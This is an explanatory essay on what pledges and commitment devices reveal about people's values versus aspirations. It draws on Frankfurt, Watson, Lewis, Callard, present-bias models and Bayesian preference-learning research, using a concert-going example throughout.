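# Pledges as Evidence of What People Value or Aspire to Value

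## What could a pledge tell a system that learns what people want?

A pledge is a stated commitment about one's own future conduct, usually made in front of others. People pledge to give away a tenth of their income, to stop drinking, or to stay married. A preference learner is a system that infers what a person wants from their choices, statements or other behaviour. Examples include the recommender behind a video site and the process that trains a chatbot on users' ratings. Such a system can treat a pledge as data about the person who made it, but people pledge for different reasons, which imply different things about what they want.

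Suppose a woman tells her friends she will go to a classical concert every month for a year, then buys a non-refundable season ticket. We can understand her in at least three ways.

On the endorsement reading, her concern for the music is already an actual value, one that guides her choices and that she endorses on reflection, though it may still lose to temptation. She doesn't trust herself to go out on a wet Thursday after work, and the pledge helps her act on the value then. She would make much the same arrangement if nobody were watching. In two years she would still want to go to concerts, and she would still miss some of them without a ticket.

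On the identity reading, the pledge is a claim to be a certain kind of person, in her case a cultured one. If she makes the claim for her friends, she would probably stay home without them. But she may also be making it to herself. Self-signalling means acting partly to give oneself evidence about what kind of person one is, so she could have reason to go to a concert even if no one else would ever hear about it. What she chooses in two years depends on whether she still wants the identity, and she may have taken up climbing by then if all her friends have.

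On the aspiration reading, she does not yet care much about classical music, but she has glimpsed something in it and is trying to come to value it. She is like the person in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), by the philosopher Agnes Callard, who sets out to appreciate classical music before she can fully access its worth. If no one were watching, she would still go, but it would feel like work, and if she followed only tonight's tastes, she would pick something else. In two years, she may be attending gladly, for reasons she could not have given at the start, or she may have failed to acquire the value and stopped going.

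Real people mix these motives, but the readings are still worth separating because a system that picks the wrong one will make wrong predictions about her. Some of those mistakes won't become apparent for two years.

### A statement and a choice at once

Economists usually sort evidence about wants into two kinds. Revealed preferences are what an observer infers from people's choices. *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (2025) traces the idea to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 that purchases show what consumers prefer, if consumers get the most they can from their income at the prices they face. Stated preferences are what people report about themselves. According to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), these tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers, while behaviour reflects context and trade-offs. The common advice is to trust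 revealed preferences over stated ones.

A pledge fits neither category well. The woman's announcement is a statement about an ideal. The ticket is a purchase, but it gives her only future options, and she has not yet made the twelve choices between the concert hall and the sofa. An observer who strictly applies Samuelson's method learns only that, in the week she bought the ticket, she preferred it to the money.

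Even a real choice can be a poor guide to what is good for the chooser. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences, which make sense of a person's observed actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They list five factors that make a gap between the two more likely: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choices that play out over time. The concert ticket is a choice that plays out over time, and on the aspiration reading it also involves limited experience.

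### Binding a later self

The ticket may also be a commitment device, an arrangement by which a person restricts their own later options or makes some of them less attractive. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, review the research on such devices and add a test of motive. The person must mainly want help carrying out a plan they might otherwise wreck themselves, and must have no strategic purpose towards other people. In an example close to the concert ticket, a season pass to the opera may count if the buyer wants help sticking to a plan to become more cultured, but not if she is trying to keep her husband away from a football game. They conclude that choice data alone cannot identify a commitment device, because the same purchase can serve either purpose.

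That conclusion affects all three readings. If the woman bought her ticket to impress her friends, then by this test it was not a commitment device. The opera-goer who plans to *become* more cultured sounds at least as much like someone aspiring to a value as someone protecting one she has.

Bryan and colleagues also place commitment devices on a scale from hard to soft. Hard ones carry large penalties or rewards, and the hardest remove an option, while soft ones carry only a psychological penalty. Telling friends is soft. The ticket is harder, though less hard than it looks, since the money is gone whether she attends or not. Buying it reduces the price at the door to zero and may make an evening at home feel more wasteful. They admit that economic theory explains soft commitments badly. Standard models don't make clear why anyone should treat them as more than cheap talk, although they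 seem to be more common than hard ones.

Why would anyone need a device against herself? The usual answer is present bias: giving extra weight to immediate rewards, so that plans made earlier are later abandoned. In 1999 the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, analysed a simple version in which a person counts everything that happens now in full and multiplies everything later by a number β below 1. (Their model also has an ordinary discount rate for the long run, which the example here leaves out.)

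Suppose a concert takes the woman 6 units of effort on the night and gives her 8 units of satisfaction afterwards, and her β is 0.5. When she plans the year, both the effort and the satisfaction lie in the future, so β discounts both. The concert is worth 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 6 = 1, and she intends to go. On the night the effort is immediate, so β discounts only the satisfaction. The same concert is now worth 0.5 × 8 − 6 = −2, and she stays at home.

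Whether she does anything about this depends on her foresight. Sophisticated agents foresee their own later choices, while naive agents assume they will act as they now wish. As O'Donoghue and Rabin point out, only sophisticated people would want to limit their own options, because naive people see no danger to guard against. The endorsement reading therefore holds only if the woman has some insight into her own weakness. A naive woman might buy the same ticket because she is sure she will use it twelve times and it costs less than twelve single tickets.

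Many people are probably in between, aware that they are biased but underestimating how much. Suppose she takes her β to be 0.7. She then expects the night itself to be worth 0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4, and thinks that an immediate embarrassment of 1 unit from letting her friends down will be enough to get her out of the door. When the time comes, the night is actually worth −2 to her, so she stays at home and is embarrassed as well. She can therefore break a pledge even though she held the value all along.

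### Weighing the readings

A learner that cannot see motives has to work with probabilities, and the standard tool is Bayes' rule. It starts from a prior, the probability of a hypothesis before the new evidence comes in. It then needs a likelihood, the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The result is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in:

posterior = (likelihood × prior) ÷ overall probability of the evidence

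*Observability Increases the Demand for Commitment Devices* (Exley and Naecker, 2017) reports an experiment with students signing up for free workshops at a Stanford University centre. Students learned that they would receive a $15 gift card if they attended, and they could choose to give up any part of it if they didn't. This choice was private in one group and public in the other, where the organiser would see it. The organiser recorded attendance in both groups, so they differed only in who knew about the commitment. In the public group 65% put some money at stake, compared with 41% in the private group.

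Now take a student who committed in public. How probable is it that she would also have done so in private?

- The prior is 0.41, the share who committed when no one would know.
- Assume that an audience never puts anyone off. The likelihood of a public commitment from a student of this kind is then 1.
- The overall probability of a public commitment is 0.65.
- The posterior is 1 × 0.41 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.63.

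So the public commitment raises the probability from 41% to 63%, and leaves more than a one-in-three chance that she committed only because the organiser would see it. These figures are rough, because the two groups had only 60 students in total and the difference in take-up falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

The same arithmetic applies to the concert pledge, with the three readings in place of the kinds of student. If her announcement and her ticket were equally probable under all three readings, the posterior would equal the prior. A pledge helps the learner choose between readings only if it is more probable under some than under others, which depends on the pledge's details.

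### Which details of a pledge matter

The most obvious consideration is whether the pledge is public or private. If the woman had bought her ticket and told no one, a wish to impress friends would no longer be a possible explanation, but self-signalling still would be.

Asking people to put money behind a pledge is an imperfect test of sincerity. Fewer people will pay to make a promise than will make one for free, but Exley and Naecker's results suggest that some will pay to make an impression. Students staked an average of $8.87 when the organiser could see the amount and $5.17 when the organiser could not. The stakes also had no visible effect on behaviour. Attendance was 52% in the private group, 58% in the public group and 55% among students who were not offered a commitment, and the sample was too small to distinguish between these figures.

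Pledges also differ in whether they can be revoked. A refundable ticket would have left the woman free to change her mind, and someone who fears only her own laziness has good reason to give up that freedom. An aspirant, however, may want either to lock herself in, because the early concerts will be the dullest, or to keep a way out in case they turn out not to have the value she hoped for. Irrevocability therefore probably favours the endorsement reading, but only slightly.

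The last detail is whether the pledge is about an act or a kind of person. A bank statement can prove "I will give 10%" false, but no single month can refute "I am a giver". *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes human preferences as layered, from immediate urges through practical goals to longer-term commitments and abstract values, and it puts both plans and identities in the layer of commitments. That layer is too coarse for interpreting pledges, because the two kinds of pledge differ in how much evidence they give about later behaviour.

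People's ratings of chatbots offer some evidence for this difference. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses data on 1,396 people who first rated how much seven general qualities, such as factuality and creativity, mattered to them in AI answers, and then scored 29,347 actual answers. The stated priorities barely predicted which measurable features of the text people rewarded, although people who prized a quality did tend to favour models that *other* participants perceived as strong on it. Specific requests were more predictive; people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later scores. Rating a chatbot is very different from making a pledge, and the result about requests comes from an exploratory analysis. Still, it suggests that a promise to attend monthly concerts should predict concert-going better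 than a declaration of love for the arts.

### What alignment research means by "values"

These distinctions matter for AI because most alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, does not make them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review led from Google Research, covers 94 papers on aligning AI with values. It found that 79% neither defined nor described "values", and that 82% used preferences as a stand-in. It also found that 87% used some form of utility maximisation, which gives outcomes a numerical score and seeks the highest.

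The review started from four well-known papers and drew on work from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, favouring the most cited, so it describes the influential mainstream up to 2024. Pairs of annotators agreed about 85% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or on principles, but only about half the time on whether it treated values as fixed or changing, so the finding that 53% treated them as fixed deserves little weight. Smart and colleagues are open critics of the economic approach and wrote the questions themselves. Their main result is still hard to dispute, since training on human feedback consists largely of collecting comparisons between answers and fitting a score to them.

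If a learner of this kind fits one fixed ranking to the concert-goer's options, the ticket she bought in September and the sofa she chose in February contradict each other, and the learner must treat one of them as an error. It can represent a value she is still acquiring, or a choice that depends on who is watching, only if its designers build in those possibilities.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) identifies a related mathematical difficulty. A standard reward function scores each moment by the situation and the action taken in it, then adds up the scores. Such a function cannot easily express the desire to keep a promise unless the designer includes the relevant history in the description of the situation. Without that history, an evening at the concert hall gets the same score whether or not the person attending had promised to go.

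## What is the difference between valuing something and aspiring to value it?

To design a preference learner that represents a value someone is still acquiring, a designer needs to know how such a value differs from one the person already has. The difference depends on what valuing is, which philosophers disagree about. Most accept that valuing something is not simply wanting it. For example, a smoker who is trying to quit may badly want a cigarette but see nothing good in having one.

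### Wanting, judging and wanting to want

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt explained such conflicts by sorting desires into two orders. First-order desires are for things or actions, such as a cigarette or an evening on the sofa. Second-order desires are about other desires, such as the smoker's wish to stop craving cigarettes. Frankfurt gave most weight to what he called second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. People can also want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who would like to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients better, but does not want to take the drug.

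On the endorsement reading, the concert-goer has two first-order desires on a wet Thursday, to hear the music and to stay on the sofa, and a second-order volition to act on the desire for the music. On the aspiration reading, she has the same volition but barely any desire for the music yet. Frankfurt's distinction between first-order and second-order desires therefore describes both cases well enough, but he used it to explain free will and what makes someone a person, and did not offer a theory of valuing.

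In 1975, Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is still only a desire. If a smoker's craving has no special authority over him, there is no obvious reason why his wish to be rid of it should. Watson proposed that a person's values are the ends and principles that she would, in a calm moment and without deceiving herself, describe as making up a good life. A person can also have desires that are unrelated to her values. Watson's example is a squash player who, while losing humiliatingly, wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racket but sees no good in doing so.

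A person can also judge something good without desiring it. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), a symposium of three papers, Michael Smith discusses people who still see what is good but have lost the will to pursue it through exhaustion, illness or despair. He concludes that anyone who judges an action desirable either has some motivation to do it or is irrational.

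Watson's test gives an uncertain result for the aspirant. In a cool moment she would say that classical music is probably part of a good life, because people she respects love it and one piece once held her attention. If valuing music only requires counting it as part of a good life, she already values it, largely on hearsay. If she must also be able to say what is good about it, she does not value it. Smith's condition does not distinguish the two women, since both have some motivation to go.

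David Lewis, who also contributed to the symposium, held that to value something is to desire to desire it, as *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan, 2021) explains. He also defined what it is for something to *be* a value. In *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999), a reprint of his symposium paper, he summarizes his view that something of the right category is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*, he took those conditions to be "full imaginative acquaintance", which roughly means imagining the thing vividly and completely.

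The aspirant wants to want the music, so by Lewis's definition she already values it, even before her first concert. An aspirational value is then just an actual value whose first-order desire is still missing. Someone who finds concerts dull and goes only to impress her friends might also wish she liked the music, so that the evenings would pass more quickly. She too wants to want it, so the definition may count her as valuing it. Lewis could exclude her, along with Frankfurt's doctor, by requiring that she want the desire for its own sake, but this would not exclude the aspirant.

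The ideal conditions do not seem to restore the distinction between valuing something and aspiring to value it. The aspirant might value the music now but stop once she had fully imagined a life with it, in which case it would not be a value for her. But that is a difference between valuing something and being right to value it, and a lifelong music-lover could be wrong in the same way. The aspirant also cannot fully imagine that life, because she cannot yet hear what practised listeners hear, which is what she hopes to change. Lewis also thought that different goods might call for different conditions of acquaintance, and that nobody may be able to imagine several of them properly at once. If so, there may be no single viewpoint from which the woman could compare a life of concerts with a life of climbing.

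Lewis could reply that the two women value the same thing and differ only in how much they desire it. This is somewhat plausible, because the aspirant does care about the music in a way that most people who skip concerts don't. But an actual value both guides a person's choices and has her endorsement on reflection, and Lewis's definition requires only something like the endorsement. Both women need help getting to the concert hall, but the second also needs help staying awake once she is there.

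### Callard's aspirant

Agnes Callard developed a theory of cases like the second woman's, first in *Proleptic Reasons* and then in her book *Aspiration: The Agency of Becoming* (2018). Her main example is two students in a music class, whom Katsafanas (2019) names Brad and Jane in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*. Brad wants a good grade and would be content to get one without understanding music. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would refuse any method that didn't also help her appreciate music. She can't say to her own satisfaction what she expects to gain. She uses tricks that someone who already valued music would not need, such as promising herself chocolate for listening a little longer and daydreaming about walking into a concert hall as someone who loves what she is about to hear.

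Jane only partly grasps the value she is after, which makes her conduct puzzling. In *Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything* (2018), an interview for Conversations with Tyler, Callard recounts a paradox from Plato's *Meno*: you cannot inquire into what you don't know, because you would not know how to start, and you don't need to inquire into what you already know. Values raise a similar difficulty. If Jane already values music, she has nothing to acquire, and if she sees no value in it, she has no reason to begin.

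Callard's solution is that Jane acts on a proleptic reason (from the Greek for "anticipation"), which has two faces. The proximate face is what appeals to Jane now, such as the grade and the chocolate. The distal face reflects the character and motives of the person she is trying to become, who listens because the music is worth hearing.

Callard argues by elimination that these two considerations form a single reason. If Jane said that she listens because music is valuable in itself, she would be claiming to love it more than she does. If she mentioned only the grade, she would be giving Brad's reason rather than her own. If she gave both as separate reasons, she would sound like someone who already loves music but has, oddly, enrolled in a class on how to appreciate it. In Callard's view, Jane's single reason is double because Jane herself is changing.

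An aspirant also knows that her idea of the goal is not quite right, and expects to improve it. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, stresses that Callard sees this as a gradual process. People imagine, try things out and drift back, and they often find that they have been aspiring for some time without ever deciding to. A dramatic moment of resolve is one episode in this longer change, so the concert-goer may have been aspiring to value the music for years before she made her pledge.

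Callard separates aspiration from two things that resemble it. One is ambition, a large project that fits within values the person already has. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* (Wolfson, 2024), a long critique of Callard's book, cites her example of a student who enters medical school for a stable career. Ambitious people may need help reaching a goal, but aspirants also need help understanding what the goal is. If the concert-goer wants to be able to talk about music at dinner with an employer who loves it, she is ambitious, because she already knows what she wants. A good set of notes might serve her as well as a season ticket.

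The other is self-cultivation, in which a person changes her own desires for the sake of something she already wants. The review in The Philosophers' Magazine gives the example of taking a drug to reduce a craving for alcohol. Another example is joining a gym for the sake of health and hoping to learn to love exercise. The gym member works on her desires much as Jane does, but she can judge her success by her health. Jane has to learn what would count as success from the value she is still trying to grasp, and she may change her mind about it as she learns.

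Callard also argues, less convincingly, that people can aspire only to what is good. In her view, a would-be gangster is merely ambitious, because that life offers nothing to learn to value beyond money and power. Thomason finds this too moralistic and offers the example of Motörhead, whose singer wanted it to be the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world. The musicians could surely work towards that while being as uncertain as Jane about what they would find. A preference learner that adopted Callard's restriction would have to decide which goals were good before it could class anyone as an aspirant. Without the restriction, it would only need to determine whether the person was trying to learn to value something.

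### Can she reason her way there from what she wants now?

Many philosophers hold that a person's reasons must connect with what she already cares about. Bernard Williams gave this view, internalism about reasons, its best-known form. I have a reason to do something, on his view, only if I could arrive at the motivation for it by sound deliberation from my present desires, loyalties and other motives. Williams allowed deliberation to include a good deal of imagination. Callard argues that proleptic reasons still don't qualify. Applied to the concert-goer, her argument runs roughly as follows:

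1. The woman now has a slight desire to hear classical music.
2. That desire could explain her doing things that satisfy it, such as leaving the radio on. It cannot explain her working for a year to make it stronger.
3. What justifies the year's work is the worth of the music, most of which she cannot yet appreciate.
4. She can't get from her present desires to that worth by deliberating, however imaginatively. If she could, she would not need the concerts.
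5. So her reason for the year's work is not internal.

Work other than Callard's also supports the fourth step. In *Beyond Words* (2017), Ebels-Duggan argues that there are many values we can't fully appreciate just by considering someone's report of the reasons for them. We need to experience the thing itself. The woman can read in the programme notes that a slow movement is consoling, but reading this can't make her hear it that way.

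The second step is more doubtful, because she may have other desires that explain the effort. Callard gives an example of her own, in which Anne and Sue enjoy music equally. Sue is content with that, while Anne aspires to appreciate music more, and only Anne has a reason to take a class. Their desires for music are equal, so those desires cannot be what gives Anne her reason. The natural reply, which is Lewis's, is that Anne also desires to desire music more. Callard answers that Anne has this second-order desire only because of the value of music, so it traces back to the same faint appreciation that was too weak to explain her efforts.

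Wolfson replies that Anne, unlike Sue, is dissatisfied, and that this dissatisfaction is as much a part of Anne's present motives as any other desire. It may also be strong, however little she enjoys music. Wolfson's position is more convincing. Being curious, or fed up with missing something, can be an excellent internal reason to enrol in a class.

An aspirant's present motives can justify starting to pursue a new value without determining what she will eventually care about. This matters for a preference learner because one tempting way to interpret people is to start from what they want now, remove their mistakes and lapses of will, and treat the result as what they really want.

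The earlier example of present bias shows where this goes wrong. On the endorsement reading, a concert took 6 units of effort and gave 8 of satisfaction, and the woman stayed at home because she counted the later satisfaction at half its value. Removing the bias gives 8 − 6 = 2, so she goes. Now suppose she is an aspirant who would get only 3 units of satisfaction. Removing the bias gives 3 − 6 = −3, so she still stays at home. After two years of practice she might get 10 units of satisfaction for 2 of effort, a net gain of 8, but removing the bias from her present figures cannot produce that result.

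The learner could look elsewhere, for instance at what happened to similar people who attended for two years. It would then be forecasting how she will change, which is different from working out what her present desires imply. Such a forecast would also include changes she isn't aiming at, such as a growing fondness for the bar at the interval. (Whether her later enjoyment ought to count at all is a separate dispute.)

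One could object that she already wants pleasure, and that ten units of it later are worth the effort now. That fully explains why some people take up music, and Callard would call them self-cultivators. They should be just as happy with any other hobby that promised as much pleasure. It would be harder to explain someone's choice this way if they turned down such a hobby because it wasn't music.

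### Ordinary reasons may be enough

Katsafanas accepts that people try to acquire new values, but doubts that they need a new kind of reason to do it. His counterexample is his own history as a runner. He once hated running, though he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and meeting a challenge. He set out to make himself enjoy running itself. As it became easier, he began to notice pleasures he had missed, such as the sense of control over his fatigue, and he eventually loved it. He had sufficient reasons to run at every stage, though those reasons changed as he changed.

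Katsafanas also rejects Callard's argument by elimination, since ordinary reasons often combine without simply adding up. A skilled athlete wants opponents who might beat him and also wants to win. Neither desire alone explains his choice of opponents, since he could make the game harder by tying his shoes together or win easily by playing against children. Yet nobody concludes that athletes act on a special kind of reason with two faces. Katsafanas also doesn't think that Jane's vagueness about her goal sets her apart. People who are quarreling seldom see all the old resentments that drive them, but they are still acting for reasons. Jane can at least say that music seems valuable to her and that people she admires understand it better than she does.

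Callard's best answer is that the example of running starts from things Katsafanas already valued, namely fresh air, a clear head and a challenge. At first, then, he looks like a self-cultivator, and a hard walk in the hills might have served him nearly as well. Jane is different because she rejects substitutes and treats her boredom as a fault in her listening. A series of sufficient reasons can explain why she turns up each week, but not why she would regard a year that ended with top marks and no less boredom as a failure.

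Katsafanas could reply that she simply wants to appreciate music, which is an ordinary desire with an ambitious goal. That seems to me to explain her behaviour, so we may not need the new category of reason.

But even if all Jane's reasons are ordinary ones, she still differs from a music-lover, because she is working towards a value that the music-lover already has.

### Do aspirants want anything?

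Wolfson objects that Callard's aspirants never seem to want the thing they are pursuing. Callard's example, Jane, believes that music is valuable, but takes almost no pleasure in it and reproaches herself for this. Wolfson remarks that, for all Jane cares about music itself, it could as well be snail-racing. Callard credits aspirants with a partial grasp of a value, but her analysis of their reasons leaves out that grasp. Jane is left with only a present reason that has little to do with music, such as the grade, and a future reason that she does not yet have.

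Wolfson offers two more believable versions of the student. The first was drawn in by some experience, perhaps hearing a piece that baffled and intrigued her, or noticing that her friends were getting more out of a performance than she was. She takes the class because she is interested, and when her enthusiasm flags she reminds herself of what interested her. She doesn't need an anticipated reason, because her current one is good enough. The second student is a striver. Her reasons are also ordinary, but they are about herself. She feels guilty about not appreciating something she believes a person ought to appreciate, and she wants to be rid of the defect.

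Wolfson also disagrees with Callard about Alcibiades, the young politician in Plato's *Symposium*. Alcibiades declares that nothing matters more to him than becoming the best man he can be, and that nobody can help him more than Socrates. Callard treats him as an aspirant who fails because he pursues honour at the same time.

Wolfson sees little sign that Alcibiades wants philosophy at all. Alcibiades hopes to trade sex for wisdom, and he sulks when Socrates proposes that they think things through together instead. His declaration is about as solemn as a pledge can be, but on Wolfson's reading he makes it out of shame, without any desire for the life he says he wants.

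Callard's best reply to this objection is to take her own phrase "partial grasp" more seriously than she sometimes does. She describes Jane's valuation of music as weak, not absent, and she allows that aspirants begin with an inkling that moves them to look further. Ebels-Duggan's point about experience fits this well. If full appreciation of a value requires direct experience, a little experience may give a little appreciation, enough to make someone want more but too little for her to know what the rest will be like. On this version, the aspirant has some desire for the music but thinks the music deserves a stronger one. Callard could then keep the distinction between aspiring to a value and having it, but she would have to give up much of her case against internalism, because even a small desire, if real, gives Jane an ordinary reason to start.

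The repair also shows how easily aspiration can turn into something else. Wolfson's striver wants to be a person who appreciates music, which is very close to the identity reading of a pledge. Without some desire for the music, little would separate her from an aspirant. Callard holds that trying to value something differs from pretending to. Thomason agrees, but doubts that people can easily tell which they are doing. Someone new to yoga may not know whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so, particularly if everyone around her thinks she ought to enjoy it.

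### What the pledge is evidence of

Suppose a learner knows only about the concert-goer's announcement and her ticket. If Frankfurt is right about the structure of desire, the announcement and ticket are evidence of a second-order volition: she wants her desire for the music to be the one that moves her. They reveal little about how strong that desire is, and buying a ticket in advance suggests that she doubts its strength. For Watson, the pledge would be evidence of a judgement about what belongs in a good life. That evidence would be good if she made the pledge calmly and could defend it, but poor if she made it after drinking.

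On Lewis's definition, the pledge is evidence that she wants to want the music, and therefore that she values it. A learner built on that definition would record the value and have no reason to check whether she had finished acquiring it. It might then interpret her yawns in October as a lapse of will, when she did not yet hear much in the music.

On Callard's account, the learner should infer from the pledge that the woman has glimpsed something in the music and is trying to see more of it. It should put less trust in her description of the goal, which is the part she understands least. She may pledge herself to Beethoven's symphonies, end up devoted to string quartets and consider the year a complete success. If Wolfson is right, the learner also needs to know what drew her in. If she couldn't get a piece of music out of her head, that would suggest she is starting to value the music. If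 she was drawn only by the thought of being someone who goes to concerts, the pledge is better evidence of how she wants to see herself.

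## Does choosing to be bound reveal a value the person already holds?

The endorsement reading is the easiest of the three to turn into an algorithm. It assumes that a person has a stable value and a weakness that keeps them from acting on it, so a learner that models the weakness can infer the value. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built such a learner in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. One of their examples is a man who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes he could quit. A system that assumes people do roughly what is best for them may predict his behaviour well and still infer that he values smoking.

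### Working back from a detour

The algorithm simulates people with many combinations of tastes, beliefs and biases, and works out which of them would probably have acted as the real person did. The simulated people walk through a small grid of streets looking for lunch. At every step, the walker gives each possible move a value, made up of the utility it brings and the utility of whatever she expects to do afterwards. She then chooses by a softmax rule:

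probability of a move ∝ exp(α × value of the move)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and α measures how reliably she picks the better option. If one move is worth 4 to her and the only alternative is worth 2.5, she picks the better move half the time when α is 0, 82% of the time when α is 1, and 99% of the time when α is 3.

Economists model present bias with hyperbolic discounting, in which utility that will arrive d steps from now counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets the strength of the bias. The β in the earlier concert example cut everything later by the same fraction, whereas here value falls steeply at first and then levels off as the delay grows. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the walker would rather have $100 today. If both sums are thirty days further off, the $110 is worth $3.44 and the $100 only $3.23, so she would rather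 wait the extra day for the $110.

To value a move, the walker also has to predict her own later choices. The value of a move that lies d steps ahead is:

value = utility ÷ (1 + kd) + expected value of the next move, at delay d + 1

A naive walker assumes her later self will choose using today's delays. If a donut is four steps away, she expects it to be no more tempting when she reaches it than it is now. A sophisticated walker resets the delay to zero when she imagines standing outside the shop. Real choices always happen at a delay of zero, so only the sophisticated walker correctly predicts what she will choose.

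Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with Alice, who is naive, and Beth, who is sophisticated. Their neighbourhood has a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a donut chain, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly nearer to where they start. D2 is on the shortest route to the cafe, though a longer route avoids it. Each restaurant gives some utility on arrival and some a step later, so a place can be tempting at first and regretted later.

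To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose a donut gives 6 units on arrival and takes away 4 a step later, while the cafe gives nothing on arrival and 10 units a step later. D1 is three steps from the start, D2 is four, and the cafe is six by the short route and eight by the long one. With k = 1, the options look like this:

| Option | Value at the start | Value outside D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Donut at D1 | 0.70 | |
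| Donut at D2 | 0.53 | 4.00 |
| Cafe by the short route | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| Cafe by the long route | 1.00 | |

Alice sets off for the cafe by the short route, reaches D2, and eats a donut. Beth foresees that the short route would lead her to a donut worth 0.53, so she takes the long one. If someone closed the long route, she would settle for D1.

Suppose an observer sees only Beth's detour. Someone who simply preferred donuts would have gone to D1. If Beth is sophisticated and never chooses at random, the cafe's later pay-off must also be more than 7 units, or she would have gone to D1, and less than 16, or she could have walked past D2 without giving in. If her choices are somewhat noisy (α = 5), a sophisticated walker with the tastes above takes the detour about 76% of the time and a naive one about 21%, so the detour is also evidence that she knows her own weakness.

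The algorithm estimates utilities, beliefs, k, α and type (unbiased, naive or sophisticated) together. It starts with every combination equally probable within fixed ranges, then applies Bayes' rule to the observed path. Joint estimation matters because different explanations can fit the same path. Suppose there is also a noodle shop, which has closed, perhaps without Beth knowing. She may have gone that way for noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the cafe, in which case her route had nothing to do with temptation.

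### How well do people agree with the algorithm?

Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm's conclusions with people's. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the restaurants and saw two earlier trips to the cafe. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's path and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In the second experiment, 71 people saw one of the paths without that background. They more often suggested that the walker didn't know which shops were open or just liked one donut shop better than the other, and the algorithm also scored these explanations higher. People saw a detour as self-control mainly when they already had reason to think the walker preferred the cafe. Pledges may work the same way, in which case a pledge would be good evidence of how someone protects a value but weaker evidence that she has it.

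The third experiment showed the same person having lunch three times. He went to the donut chain twice and took the long route to the cafe once. An algorithm that doesn't account for present bias infers that he prefers donuts and must treat the trip to the cafe as noise. Evans and colleagues' algorithm, which does account for it, gave a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the cafe, and that figure rose when they lowered the prior probability of very noisy choices.

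Of 50 human judges, 27 (54%) also thought he preferred the cafe, which is close to an even split. The reported margin of error of 7 percentage points includes 50%, and the usual formula for 50 yes-or-no answers gives a margin of about 14. The result does suggest that people don't just count visits, since counting would have strongly favored the donuts. But it offers little support for the more specific claim that people, like the algorithm, infer a preference for the cafe.

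Human judgement is also an uncertain standard here, and Evans and colleagues list finding alternatives to it as a priority. People who see a detour as resistance to temptation are using the same everyday psychology that the designers built into the algorithm. If that psychology is wrong about why people bind themselves, the algorithm's conclusions will match the judges' conclusions, and both will be wrong.

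### When the commitment itself expresses the bias

Beth avoids the donut by walking further, but people can also remove a tempting option before they start. In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) represent a task as a network of paths, with a cost or reward on each step, and a commitment device as a change someone makes to the network at the start. They prove that, when the aim is to keep costs down, a sophisticated agent's total cost is never more than a fixed multiple of the lowest possible cost. But if an agent underestimates her bias even slightly, in the worst case her costs grow exponentially with the size of the task.

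One of their examples, adapted from O'Donoghue and Rabin, is a task that takes more effort the longer someone leaves it. Suppose a woman has to write a report, which will take 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday or 2.25 on Saturday, and immediate effort feels twice as bad to her as later effort. If she is sophisticated, she knows that on Friday she would put it off again, because writing it that day would feel like 3 units of effort and leaving it until Saturday would feel like only 2.25. On Thursday she therefore compares 2 units now with 2.25 on Saturday, and writes the report at once.

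If she can sign a binding promise on Thursday to finish on Friday, she weighs 2 units now against 1.5 tomorrow. She signs, and the report takes 1.5 units when it would have taken 1. She is fully aware of her bias, but the promise still reflects her reluctance to work on Thursday. A binding choice is better evidence of a considered value when the person makes it well before any of the effort is due. The concert-goer who pledges in August for a season that starts in October meets this condition, but someone who promises on a wet Thursday to start going next week may not.

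### What the detour model leaves out

In the lunch model, each person's utilities stay fixed. If Beth found vegetarian food dull but was trying to learn to like it, the algorithm could explain her detours by assigning the cafe a large delayed pay-off. It would then predict that she would keep needing the detour for as long as donuts tempted her, and could not predict that she might one day walk past D2 because she had come to prefer the cafe's lentils.

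The model also leaves out the effect of being watched. If a colleague who admired healthy eaters had joined Beth, the algorithm would include the value of the colleague's approval in its estimate of how much she likes the cafe, and would predict her choices less accurately when she had lunch alone. A designer could add audiences and changing tastes to the model, but telling the explanations apart might then require observing far more than three lunches.

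### The concert pledge as a choice from a set

A pledge also contains words, which the lunch model does not represent. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a more general method. A robot can learn from many kinds of behaviour, including a demonstration, a spoken instruction or a press of the off switch, and the paper treats each as a choice from a set of options. The options are often implicit. When someone switches a robot off, for example, the alternative is to leave it alone.

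The designer specifies the options and a grounding function, which maps each option to the conduct it would lead to. If the person switches the robot off, it stands still, and if they leave it alone, it carries on. When the person switches it off, the robot can therefore infer that standing still was better than its plan. The softmax rule gives the probability of the person's choice under each hypothesis about what they want, and Bayes' rule uses it to update the probabilities of those hypotheses.

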